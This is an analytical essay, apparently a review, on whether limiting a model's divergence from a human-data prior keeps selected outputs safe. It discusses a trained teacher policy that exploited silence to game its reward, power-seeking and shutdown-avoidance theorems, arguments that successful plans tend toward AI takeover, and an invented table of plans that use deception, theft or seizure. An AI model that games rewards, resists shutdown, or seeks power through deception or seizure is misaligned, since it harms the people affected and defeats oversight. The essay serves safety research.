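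One example is an image made of black, white and dark grey pixels. The white pixels are rare, and a person would pick them out as the anomalies. Black pixels are a thousand times as common as white ones, but their shades are spread over a region of colour space a thousand times as large, so black and white pixels have the same density. A detector that looks for low density therefore flags only one particular shade of dark grey.

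Changing the coordinates doesn't change the total probability of any set of points, which is another reason to talk about kinds of output. The proof doesn't apply directly to text, because text is discrete, but Le Lan and Dinh note that the choice of tokens or language has a similar effect. A model trained mostly on English may give the same threat a very different probability in Finnish than in English. Le Lan and Dinh also note that using total probabilities requires choosing how to divide outputs into kinds.

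### Low probability as an alarm

Machine learning researchers have tested whether low probability can identify anomalies. They train a model on normal data, then check whether it gives anomalies lower probabilities than normal items. On images, the anomalies can get higher probabilities instead. In the best-known case, the normal data are CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles, and the anomalies are photographs of house numbers. Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026), in *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, cite a test in which the house number got a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 photograph in about 94 percent of pairs.

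*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists two of several explanations that researchers have proposed. High-density regions can lie outside the typical set, just as twenty heads does, and low-level features that many sets of images share can dominate the likelihood, so that what an image shows has little effect on it. Other work that Kim and colleagues review found that simple images get higher likelihoods than complicated ones, whatever they depict.

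Kim and colleagues defend using low likelihood to detect anomalies, at least in tables of numbers such as medical or financial records. They compared it with 13 other detectors on 47 of these datasets. Low likelihood had the best average result, ranking an anomaly as more suspicious than a normal item about 86 percent of the time, against 84 percent for the runner-up. They say the results differ from those for images because most of the tables have fewer than 100 columns, which are only loosely related, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers and its neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

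Long texts resemble images more than tables in both respects. Kim and colleagues also tried their method on texts that another model had condensed into lists of numbers. It ranked the pair correctly about 76 percent of the time on one collection of news articles but only 50 percent of the time on film reviews, which is no better than chance. The other deep-learning detectors did little better on the film reviews. So low probability can be a reasonable warning sign in some settings, but it has to be tested in each one.

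A model that fits normal data better doesn't necessarily detect outliers better. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) fitted a density model to features of ordinary photographs. As they made the fit steadily worse, the model got steadily better at detecting unusual photographs. They use Bayes' rule to explain the general problem. Whether an item is an outlier depends on how probable it is among outliers and how probable it is among normal items, but a model of normal data gives only the second probability.

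The same reasoning applies to danger. As before, let h be the total probability of dangerous outputs. If a developer knows only that an output came from the low-probability tail, then:

P(dangerous given low probability) = h × P(low probability given dangerous) / P(low probability)

Suppose the tail consists of the 1 percent of draws with the lowest probability per token. If it also contains 1 percent of dangerous outputs, an output from the tail is just as likely to be dangerous as an average one. If it contains half of them, an output from the tail is 50 times as likely to be dangerous. Determining that factor requires empirical evidence, not just a model of what people write.

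### Common harms and rare successes

It is easy to find examples of every combination of rarity and harm.

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Common | A thank-you note | A fraudulent email asking for bank details |
| Rare | AlphaGo's move 37 | A workable plan to poison a city's water supply |

Fraud and coercion are ordinary human behavior. People send enormous numbers of scam emails and threaten debtors, tenants and former partners. A model that imitates people well will imitate this too, especially if the prompt calls for it. For example, if the prompt is an email that begins by congratulating a stranger on winning a lottery, the most probable continuation is fraud. Staying close to the prior doesn't prevent harm in such cases, because the harmful outputs are already likely under the prior.

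Move 37 is the standard example of a rare and excellent output. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo played it in March 2016, in the second game of its match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players. Some commentators first thought it was a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had estimated a one in 10,000 chance of a human playing the move. At those odds, a best-of-10,000 search that sampled human moves would include it about 63 percent of the time, and would return it if the score ranked it first.

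A rare but good Go move shows that rare outputs aren't always bad, but it shows little more, because no Go move can hurt anybody, however unusual it is. A business plan or piece of software that people would write once in 10,000 attempts has side effects that a Go move lacks.

Rarity is also arguably a warning sign when an output acts on the world. People have tried common actions many times, noticed the bad results, and developed laws and habits to contain them. Society has survived billions of phishing emails, for example. People lack this experience with rare actions, so the harms could be much larger than anyone expects. But this argument rests on ignorance, which testing can reduce, and it applies to a new surgical technique as much as to a new weapon. Experience with common actions also comes from people acting at a human pace, so it may not apply to a system that can write a million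 personalised scams in an afternoon.

### How often safety-trained models give harmful answers

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) provide some of the best measurements of rare harmful outputs. They gave five language models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, including one for help writing a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. They used no jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training.

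For each request, the researchers first took a single "greedy" answer, which uses the most likely token at every step, and then drew 10,000 random answers. A separate model graded each answer for harm from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted answers graded 0.75 or higher as harmful. The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 random answers |
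|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Four of the five models look nearly harmless when judged only by their greedy answer to each request. But the greedy answer is a poor sample of a model's outputs, just as twenty heads in a row is a poor sample of coin flips. The order of the models can also change with more draws. Qwen2.5-7B gave harmful answers to more requests than Llama-3.1-8B at first, but Llama-3.1-8B had overtaken it after 1,000 draws.

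The right-hand column counts a request even if 9,999 of its 10,000 answers were fine, so it is less alarming than it looks. If h is one in 10,000, the chance of seeing at least one harmful answer in 10,000 draws is about 63 percent. If h is one in 100,000, the chance is about 10 percent. When 10,000 draws contain no harmful answer, as happened for 82 percent of the requests to Olmo-3-7B, h is probably below about 3 in 10,000.

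With so many draws, the grader's mistakes could also matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 percent of requests would have at least one false alarm. Olmo's figure was only 17.9 percent, so the grader's error rate on Olmo's answers can't have been much higher than 2 in 100,000, assuming its errors were spread evenly over the requests. The error rate might have been higher on the other models' answers.

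Angell and colleagues also found a way to estimate h with fewer draws, since observing rare outputs directly takes a huge number. They alter the model's internal activations so that it gives harmful answers much more often, and draw from this unsafe version. To correct for the alteration, they weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. This let them estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 draws.

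With this method they found that harmless-looking rewordings of a request could change h by several orders of magnitude. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) built several random distributions of prompts and estimated how often each one made twelve models run on far too long or repeat themselves. The estimates similarly varied substantially with the distribution of prompts, as well as with the model.

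The developers of the five models in Angell's experiment had trained them to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, so none of them is a raw human-data prior. This training made harmful answers to these requests rare, so for such models low probability and harm go together. A model trained only to predict human writing might respond to a request for a deceptive email with the email, an insult or more requests, and its h could be much higher than any of these figures. The experiment also covers only harmful content, so it doesn't measure how often a model proposes plans that take power.

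Selecting from many samples can make harmful answers common even when a safety-trained model rarely produces them. If one answer in 10,000 is harmful and the selection score happens to favor harmful answers, the top-scoring answer out of 10,000 will be harmful more often than not.

### Rare among people and rare under a model of people

A premise of the anchoring argument is that the model has copied people's reluctance to do catastrophic things. But a model can give a noticeable probability to something that no person would do.

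Ordinary training penalises a model heavily for giving a low probability to something that people wrote, but only slightly for giving some probability to things they never write. Suppose that people never take a certain action and the model gives it a probability of 0.1 percent. Reducing that probability to zero would improve the model's average log-probability on real data by only about 0.001 nats. But if 1,000 outputs are sampled and the one with the highest score is chosen, a score that ranks this action first will select it about 63 percent of the time.

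Cohen and colleagues state the point in terms of KL divergence. Training makes the model close to people, and the penalty makes the selected policy close to the model, but the selected policy may still be far from people. In the example above, a policy that takes the action exactly as often as the model does has zero KL divergence from the model but infinite KL divergence from the people the model imitates.

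Language models routinely make errors of this sort. Aboulalaâ notes that a standard model gives every token in its vocabulary some probability at every step, and suggests that the implausible tokens could together receive 3 percent. At that rate, a text of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one that no sensible writer would choose. Developers often exclude the least probable tokens when they sample from a model, which Aboulalaâ interprets as a correction for the model's errors in the tail.

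### Why an imitator can't rule out simple behavior

Cohen and colleagues argue that the problem would remain even for an ideal imitator. Their imitator assigns a weight to every computable hypothesis about how the people it observes behave. Each hypothesis is a program whose initial weight halves with every extra bit of length, which favors simple hypotheses. The imitator updates these weights by Bayes' rule as it observes people's actions. Its prediction is the weighted average of the hypotheses' predictions.

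Suppose an agent tries to maximize some reward while staying close to this imitator in KL divergence.

1. Pick an event that has never happened before but is easy to describe.
2. For every hypothesis about people, there is a twin that makes the same predictions until the event happens. From then on it predicts that people will behave like a near-perfect maximizer of the agent's reward.
3. The twin's program is longer by some number of bits, Δ. These bits describe the event, the reward and a number that sets how much reward to aim for, plus a fixed amount of code for the search. The twin therefore starts with at least 1/2^Δ of the original's weight.
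4. Since the event hasn't happened yet, the two have made identical predictions about everything observed so far. No amount of data can have changed their relative weights.
5. When the event does happen, the imitator must give the maximizer's behavior a share of at least roughly 1/2^Δ. An agent that adopts this behavior therefore moves about Δ bits from the imitator at most, and it makes this payment once, however long it goes on maximizing.

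If Δ were 20 bits, the imitator would give the maximizer's behavior a probability of about one in a million, and an agent that adopted it would have a KL divergence of about 14 nats from the imitator. The people being imitated might never behave that way in any circumstances, but the imitator can't rule it out because it has no data on them in the new situation.

More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. A person's second month of life is full of simple firsts, and a month in middle age still has a few. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A safe KL limit can therefore hardly rise as the imitator learns more.

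This argument shows what a limit permits. To conclude that the permitted behavior is dangerous, Cohen and colleagues also assume that near-maximal reward is itself dangerous, for example because an agent can get it permanently only by seizing control of whatever issues the reward. The size of Δ matters too. A budget of 20 nats is about 29 bits, or less than four bytes of code, which seems too short to describe a reward, an event and a search procedure. A fixed budget of that size might well exclude the behavior in the theorem. But a budget of 0.1 nats per token grows with the length of the text and reaches 1,000 nats after 10,000 tokens, which is enough for a program of about 180 bytes.

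Also, no computer can run the ideal imitator. Cohen and colleagues reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so a problem that affects it may well affect real models as they improve.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

To see whether real models behave similarly, Cohen and colleagues used Mixtral, a language model trained only to predict text. In each conversation, Mixtral wrote a student's lines, and a copy being trained with reinforcement learning wrote a teacher's lines. After every student reply, the teacher received a reward equal to the reply's positivity, as scored by a separate sentiment model. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens. The researchers built the teacher so that its total KL divergence from Mixtral over a conversation couldn't exceed 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

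With a limit of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the sentiment model gave its empty replies a neutral score of 0.5. The teacher used much of the 20 nats on the first few empty lines. After that, Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so each further empty line used almost none. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing, which fit more rewards into the conversation. With a limit of 10 nats, it could only partly silence the student, and it used nearly all 10 doing so.

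GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of conversations and rated the original Mixtral teacher better than the 10-nat teacher in about 85 percent of pairs, and better than the 20-nat teacher in about 89 percent. It rated the 10-nat teacher better than the 20-nat one in about 82 percent. More selection therefore made the teacher worse, even though the reward went up.

A policy that stays within 10 nats of the model can reliably do something that the model would do about once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 real teachers would respond with repeated silence to a student who says things like "I didn't want to bother you." They conclude that their teacher policy was within 10 nats of the model but further than that from real people. The limit seems tighter than it is when averaged over tokens, since a budget of 20 nats over 256 tokens is about 0.08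 nats per token. When the researchers made the conversations longer without raising the budget, empty replies were about as frequent as before in the 10-nat runs and more frequent in the 20-nat runs.

The experiment supports only part of the theory. The teacher did exploit silence, a simple behavior to which the model still gave some probability. But it didn't find silence by searching for a maximizer, so the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general remains untested. The study is also small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which the researchers discarded because the agent had learned too little. And because the teacher's empty replies were an exploit rather than a catastrophe, the result is better evidence about exploits than about plans that take power.

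### Distance from the prior doesn't rank the risks

The probability of a single output is a poor guide to danger. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* shows by a counterexample that the total distance selection moves from the prior can't rank the risks of two methods either. Suppose a model has three equally likely outputs, all worthless, and a flawed score gives the second one a point. One method can either keep the prior or move to one distribution far from it, and the other can either keep the prior or move to one nearer distribution.

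| Distribution | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL from prior (nats) | Average overestimate by the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 | 0.33 |
| Far | 70% | 15% | 15% | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| Near | 33.3% | 40% | 26.7% | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The far distribution is about twenty times as distant as the near one, but it moves away from the output that the score overrates. The far-moving method does worst if it stays at the prior, where the overestimate is 0.33, while the near-moving method's overestimate can reach 0.40.

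Distance limits how much worse the average overestimate can get. Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the change in an unsafe rate, also bounds the change in the average overestimate, at M × √(KL/2) if the score's error varies over a range of width M. In this example, where M is 1, the near distribution could have raised the overestimate by up to 0.08 and raised it by 0.07. The far one could have changed it by up to 0.37, but lowered it by 0.18. A large distance therefore removes the guarantee of a small change without showing that the change is harmful. The paper does prove that if one method can reach every distribution that another can, the first method's worst case is at least as bad as the second's.

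Other measures of distance can be more misleading. A developer selecting among instructions to a model, for example, might limit how many words may change. But the paper points out that a single added line can change a model's behavior a great deal, and a long addition can leave it almost the same. In one case it reports, an automatic rewrite of a prompt raised the share of answers that passed one of an automated judge's tests from 23.1 to 80.0 percent. The rewrite had adopted vocabulary the judge favored, and the system was no more precise at identifying defects than before.

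### What the anchoring argument needs

Proponents of anchoring can accept nearly all of this, because their argument requires only that all dangerous outputs together have a small probability under the prior, not that rare outputs be more dangerous than common ones. Suppose one output in a million is dangerous at every level of probability, so rarity is no evidence of danger. If selection makes no output more than a thousand times as likely, at most one selected output in a thousand is dangerous, the same limit as if every dangerous output were in the low-probability tail.

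On this view, move 37 is no objection, because a limit that excludes rare, harmless outputs makes a system less useful but no less safe. Common harms such as fraud are a problem for the argument because they make h large, and a developer needs some other protection against them. But the human record is reassuring about catastrophes. If people had carried out a trillion plans and none had caused a global catastrophe, the rate would probably be below about 3 in a trillion.

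That estimate measures what happened when people carried out their own plans. Some of those plans would have been catastrophic if people had had the skill, money or patience to complete them, and a more capable system might complete them. The estimate is also for people, and a model of people may assign a much higher probability to simple inhuman behavior, although Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious kind of imitator to fix this. Even a tiny h protects a useful system only if h is much smaller than the probability of the useful outputs.

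## Whether plans that achieve more also take more power

Unless dangerous plans are far rarer than useful ones, the risk depends on enrichment, which is how much more often dangerous plans succeed than plans in general. Some researchers expect enrichment to be enormous for very hard goals. They argue that a plan to take over a country's power grid is alarming because control of the grid is useful, not because the plan is rare, so a search for plans that work will tend to find plans like it. Even a prior that gives such plans a very low probability could then become dangerous if the goal were hard enough.

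### The argument that most successful plans are lethal

Rob Bensinger argues this in MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023). He calls a plan any sequence of actions that pushes the world toward some hard-to-reach state. His example of a hard goal is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which is software that runs a copy of a human brain at high speed. Suppose somebody draws a plan at random from every plan that anyone could write down, with odds that depend on its length, and knows only that it would achieve this goal. Bensinger thinks that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone. His reasons come to this:

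1. The goal is so hard that success usually requires a lot of new knowledge and technology, enough to do many other dangerous things.
2. Whatever the goal, a plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and removes potential threats.
3. People are potential threats, since they could build a rival AI. Their bodies, food, water and air are also resources.
4. Therefore the vast majority of plans that would succeed would kill everyone.

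Bensinger accepts that some successful plans are safe. He attributes the danger to the task itself rather than to the desires of whatever carries it out, so his argument applies as much to a search over a model's outputs as to an agent with its own goals.

The second premise is a form of instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources, influence and self-protection help with almost any goal. Alexander Turner, who wrote a doctoral thesis on the subject, objects to the label in *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* because Bensinger's conclusion is about most successful plans for one goal, not about what most goals have in common. Turner calls Bensinger's claim "success-conditioned convergence". In the terms used here, it means that P(dangerous given high value) is close to 1, so enrichment is close to its maximum of 1/h.

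The first premise supports this conclusion less than it seems to. A laboratory that can design a new vaccine might also be able to design a new disease, but a plan to make the vaccine doesn't have to include making the disease. Someone who achieves a hard goal may end up able to do great harm without doing any. The conclusion therefore depends mostly on the second premise, that gathering resources and removing threats makes success more likely.

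A simple model shows how this could make enrichment grow with difficulty. Suppose a plan has to overcome a series of obstacles, such as a shortage of money, a missing permit or a hostile competitor. A safe plan has a 50 percent chance of getting past each one. One plan in a million involves taking whatever is needed, and such a plan has a 90 percent chance of getting past each obstacle.

| Obstacles | Safe plans that succeed | Enrichment | Share of successful plans that are dangerous |
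|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 19 | 0.002% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 357 | 0.04% |
| 20 | 1 in a million | 113,000 | 11% |
| 30 | 1 in a billion | 979,000 | 98% |

With five obstacles, the dangerous plans are a negligible share of the successes. With thirty, they are nearly all of them, though their share of the prior hasn't changed. This is the most persuasive form of Bensinger's argument, and it works because dangerous plans have the same advantage, 90 percent to 50, at every obstacle. If seizing things helps with only five of the thirty obstacles, and the rest are chemistry problems that stolen money doesn't make easier, enrichment stays at 19. If seizing things provokes so much opposition that dangerous plans get past each obstacle only 45 percent of the time, they become rarer among the successes than they were in the prior. The argument therefore holds only if taking power keeps helping at one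 obstacle after another, even after accounting for the trouble it causes.

A related idea is Turner's "alignment tax", which is how much a planner's chance of success falls if it has to choose a safe plan. If the goal is to torture everyone forever, no safe plan exists and the danger comes from the task. If safe plans are easy to find, the danger comes from how the planner chooses. Turner thinks most of the interesting cases are in between. But a low alignment tax doesn't guarantee low enrichment, because one safe plan might work as well as any dangerous one and still be so improbable under the prior that random selection among the successes hardly ever returns it.

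### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved the best-known mathematical results on this subject in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They study Markov decision processes, a standard model in reinforcement learning. Each process has a finite number of states, actions that move an agent from one state to another, and a reward function that gives each state a number. They ask which actions are best for most reward functions.

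A small example from the video game Pac-Man shows the reasoning. The player can go left and be killed by a ghost, or go right and then choose between a cherry and an apple. Any three different rewards, say 10, 5 and 0, can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways.

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Left |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Left |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Right |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Right |
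| 5 | 0 | 10 | Right |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Right |

Going right is best in four of the six assignments. Whenever death has the highest reward, swapping its reward with the cherry's or the apple's makes survival best. With a thousand kinds of fruit, death would be best in one of every 1,001 assignments.

The general theorem extends the fruit example to whole regions of the environment. Suppose that two actions lead into separate regions and that, after relabelling some states, everything the agent could do in the first region has a counterpart in the second. The second region then offers at least as many possibilities, and for every reward function, at least as many of its reshuffled versions favor entering the second region as favor entering the first. Shutdown is usually a single state that the agent can't leave, so an agent that maximizes its long-run average reward will avoid shutdown under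 most assignments of reward to states.

Turner and colleagues also define POWER as the best reward per step that an agent could collect from the next step onward, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between two states and stay in either has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two random numbers. Ten such choices give about 0.91 and a hundred give about 0.99, so most of the gain comes from the first few options.

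These results hold for agents that choose perfectly in a finite environment they can observe completely. "Most" means most ways of reshuffling the rewards, with each reshuffling counted once, however unlikely a developer is to choose it. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the theorems as being about general tendencies across goals, not about any fixed agent. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function. They also give an environment in which gaining POWER is a detour for most reward functions. The claim that matters most for safety is that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense, and they offer it only as a conjecture.

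Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, drop the assumption of perfect choice. They consider any decision procedure that can be redirected by changing a setting, such as its reward function. If each setting that leads to one group of outcomes corresponds to n distinct settings that lead to another group, then at least n times as many settings lead to the second group. For example, a player in the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge can start by going down or by taking one of four other actions. If a procedure picks the action with the highest immediate reward, at least four times as many reshufflings of the rewards favor one of the other four actions as favor going down. The theorem doesn't cover a procedure that always goes down, whatever its reward function.

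This is a good reply to the objection that the original theorem applies only to perfect agents. Selection by a score also looks redirectable, because a different score makes a different output win. But the theorems fix the way of choosing and count goals, while enrichment fixes the goal and counts plans, weighted by their probability. The tendency across goals can therefore grow stronger while enrichment falls. Suppose the goal is to eat the cherry and a model is equally likely to propose death, the cherry or the apple. Every successful plan keeps Pac-Man alive, but so do two-thirds of all plans, so the enrichment of survival is only 1.5. With a thousand kinds of fruit, survival is best for a thousand times as many goals as death is, but its enrichment falls to 1.001 because nearly every plan now survives anyway. A strong tendency across goals thus implies very little about how much selecting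 for success would change the share of plans that take power.

### When extra power is worth the risk

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) gives a version of instrumental convergence that doesn't depend on the details of reinforcement learning. An agent moves through a decision tree of choices and chance events until it reaches a final outcome. Each strategy gives the agent a lottery, a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. An agent has more power if it can choose from a wider range of lotteries.

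Suppose one position offers every lottery that another offers, and some more. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the position with more lotteries. If that position extends the range of lotteries in every direction, as a large amount of money might, then every agent that prefers some outcomes to others is practically certain to choose it. Such an agent will also accept some risk to reach that position.

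How much risk an agent would accept to gain more power depends on what it could achieve without that power. In the following illustrations, an agent cares only about completing a task. It can work by ordinary means or try to seize more resources first, but if the seizure fails, the task fails too.

| Success by ordinary means | Success after a seizure | Seizure is worthwhile if its chance of failing is below |
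|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99% | 4% |
| 60% | 90% | 33% |
| 1% | 50% | 98% |

A seizure of resources has to be almost foolproof to be worth attempting when ordinary means nearly always work, and it can be much riskier when they nearly always fail. This supports the idea that enrichment grows with difficulty, as long as seizing resources makes the hard task much easier. If the chance of success were 1 percent with or without the seizure, the seizure wouldn't be worth any risk.

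Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, objects that some definitions of power make its usefulness a tautology. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is trivially useful, as free birthday candles are. Tarsney replies that a result about an idealized case can still be informative, and compares it to a well-known theorem that free information never makes a decision worse, although information is almost never free. Tarsney concedes that real options rarely, if ever, fit the idealized case, because most choices open some possibilities and close others.

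Tarsney also proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what agents with unknown goals will choose, because which position is better can depend on the agent's goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One position lets the agent rule out any one outcome and leaves the other three equally likely. The other lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2 and leaves the others at 1/6 each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome does better in the first position, where it can avoid that outcome for certain, than in the second, where its chance of avoiding it is 5/6. An agent that wants only one of the four outcomes does better in the second position, where it gets that outcome with a probability of 1/2 rather than 1/3.

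A demanding task resembles the goal of the agent that wants only one outcome. Power helps with such a task when it makes one improbable result happen, and helps little when it only prevents disasters. Whether control over other people is useful for a hard goal therefore depends on whether it makes that particular result more likely, which can differ between designing a drug and winning a war.

Tarsney argues that instrumental convergence is most useful for predicting behavior if agents have a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty, because that would help with nearly any goal. In a world of many powerful parties, where seeking power is risky and requires giving up other things an agent wants, the thesis may be of little predictive use. This suggests that enrichment rises steeply only if the prior contains plans with a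 realistic chance of gaining near-absolute power. Plans that involve gaining a little extra influence may succeed no more often than plans that don't.

Power in Tarsney's sense also isn't always power over other people. Tarsney imagines a group ordering pizza who all want the same toppings, and who would each give way if anyone asked for something else. Every member has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses any. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and refuse to give way. A successful plan might gain plenty of power without being dangerous, and the theorems don't separate plans that expand what everybody can do from plans that gain by taking from others.

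### Useful to have and rational to pursue

Gallow separates the claim that power would be useful to have from the claim that it is rational to pursue, which people often confuse. Being a billionaire would help Gallow with many goals, but trying to become one would take more time than the money is worth and would probably fail. Similarly, a superintelligent agent that only wants to bring somebody a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to develop advanced technology, because doing so would only delay the milk.

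To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent with random desires about every aspect of how the world might go, including its own actions. Gallow proves that in any one-off choice, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either of two actions. Choices with three or more options, or with several stages, produce some biases. The agent is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, keep its desires as they are, or allow more choices later. For example, if somebody offers it a hundred different prizes, one a day, and taking any prize ends the game, the first prize is its favorite only about one time in a hundred, so it will usually wait.

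Gallow finds no general bias toward gathering resources, or even toward staying alive. Suppose, for example, that an agent can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, and that it faces the same choice again each time it survives. An agent with random desires is more likely to play, all else equal, because playing leads to more choices. Gallow adds that an agent can be more likely to do one thing than another without being likely to do it. People asked for a number up to a billion choose 500,000,000 more often than 456,034, but hardly anyone chooses either.

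The best reply about selection is that developers don't pick goals at random. Gallow's agent might dislike the act of seizing a factory, since random desires include desires about the means. A score that measures only how quickly the factory opens doesn't penalize seizure. The even odds that Gallow proves for random desires don't apply once somebody has fixed a hard goal, and whether seizing a factory helps then depends on the facts about factories. Gallow's milk example even fits Bensinger's account, which is about goals so hard that the direct approach rarely works.

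Tarsney answers Gallow differently, arguing that if nobody knows an agent's desires, a dislike of seeking power is no more probable than a liking for it. The two should roughly cancel, and the usefulness of power then makes seeking it more likely. Tarsney also remarks that a 50 percent chance of a power-seeking superintelligence would be more than enough to worry about. Both replies concern an agent's likely behavior, though, and neither gives a value for enrichment. The part of Gallow's argument that still holds is that the success rate of dangerous plans has to include those that waste time on the way to power or fail to get it. Sharadin's *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* similarly argues that convergence arguments need an account of what it is to "promote" a goal. For enrichment, promoting a goal means raising the share of plans that achieve it, counting the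 plans that lose time or fail to get power.

### From wages to world domination

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the distinction between usefulness and pursuit, and adds a distinction of degree. Most people pursue money, but far fewer would rob a bank, even if they expected to get away with it, and hardly anyone wants total and permanent control over humanity. An argument that AI will cause a catastrophe has to show that many agents would pursue such control, a claim Thorstad calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. He finds that the usual arguments establish something weaker.

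One of Thorstad's three objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that they are mainly about avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown is no evidence that an agent wants to take over the world, even though an agent that wanted to would have reason to resist shutdown.

Another objection uses an imaginary case in which a developer replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of thousands of states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. The theorem then implies that most reward functions favor entering Dreamland, because it has so many states. If agents would go there, developers could easily make them harmless. If agents wouldn't, because one state of counting sheep is much like another, then counting states predicts their behavior poorly, and the original argument about shutdown is unconvincing too. Turner's side could reply that states in the outside world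 differ in ways that matter to most real goals, while Dreamland's don't. That is plausible, but it requires knowing something about the goals, which the theorem was supposed to do without. Enrichment avoids part of this problem by weighting plans by their probability, so a developer can't change it by describing one plan in a thousand ways.

Thorstad's remaining objection is that reshuffling somebody's values reveals little about what that person will do. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers produces a robber, but that doesn't mean Thorstad came close to being one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options greatly increases the number of harmful reshufflings without making Thorstad any more likely to do these things. The same may be true of an AI system that has learned a fair amount about morality. Thorstad asked GPT-4o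 whether, as a superintelligence told to cure cancer as quickly as possible, it would give every living person tumors to speed up its research. It refused and gave moral reasons.

These are strong points about agents, but a search by score is different. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank because Thorstad also cares about other people and the law. A procedure that ranks plans only by whether they achieve the goal has no such values, so it will rank robbery plans higher if they succeed more often. Only a score that penalizes robbery, or a prior that seldom proposes it (a small h), would prevent this. GPT-4o's refusal suggests that a trained assistant's h may be low for such plans, at least when the question spells out how horrific they are, but it isn't evidence about how well the plans would work.

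The distinction of degree applies to plans as well as agents. If plans that raise money succeed more often than plans that don't, it doesn't follow that plans to rob banks succeed even more often, or that plans to rule the world succeed most often. Bensinger's argument depends on success continuing to rise as plans take more power, all the way to the extreme, and none of the theorems shows that it does.

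### A plan for a new battery

Suppose a company asks a model for a plan to develop a new kind of battery for power grids and open the first factory. Its plans can include increasingly drastic ways of getting resources.

The mildest plan is to raise money and hire engineers. The investors and engineers agree to take part and can pull out. A more aggressive plan is to sign exclusive contracts for a scarce material. Competitors lose access to it, but the contracts expire and a regulator can overrule them. A plan might also involve deceiving people, for example by hiding failed safety tests from investors and inspectors. It might involve breaking into a competitor's computers to steal designs. The most extreme plan might be to seize mines and power stations and disable anyone who could intervene.

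Whether a plan takes power depends less on the amount of resources it gains than on whether the people affected can still refuse. Raising ten billion dollars openly doesn't count as taking power, since the investors can still pull out. Getting one million by fraud does count, at least while the fraud lasts, because investors can't withdraw their consent over a problem they don't know about. An exclusive contract would also count, even without deception, if the material had only one source and no regulator were willing to act.

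The next table gives invented figures for a model's plans, sorted by the most drastic step in each. The success rates already account for plans that fail because someone discovers the lie or resists the seizure.

| Most drastic step | Share of all plans | Success within ten years | Success within one year | Share of one-year successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raising money and hiring | 89.9% | 40% | 0.1% | 59.8% |
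| Exclusive contracts | 9% | 44% | 0.5% | 29.9% |
| Deception | 1% | 40% | 1% | 6.6% |
| Theft | 0.09% | 32% | 5% | 3.0% |
| Seizure | 0.01% | 10% | 10% | 0.7% |

If the company allows ten years, plans that involve deception, theft or seizure have an enrichment of about 0.97. Crime brings no advantage, because ten years is long enough for honest plans to work and for criminal ones to fail. If the company allows only one year, the enrichment of these plans rises to about 9, and they make up about one success in ten. The enrichment of seizure alone is about 66, but seizure was so rare to begin with that it accounts for less than 1 percent of the successes. Deception accounts for more than 6 percent, so a developer running a search like this one would see many deceptive plans before seeing a seizure.

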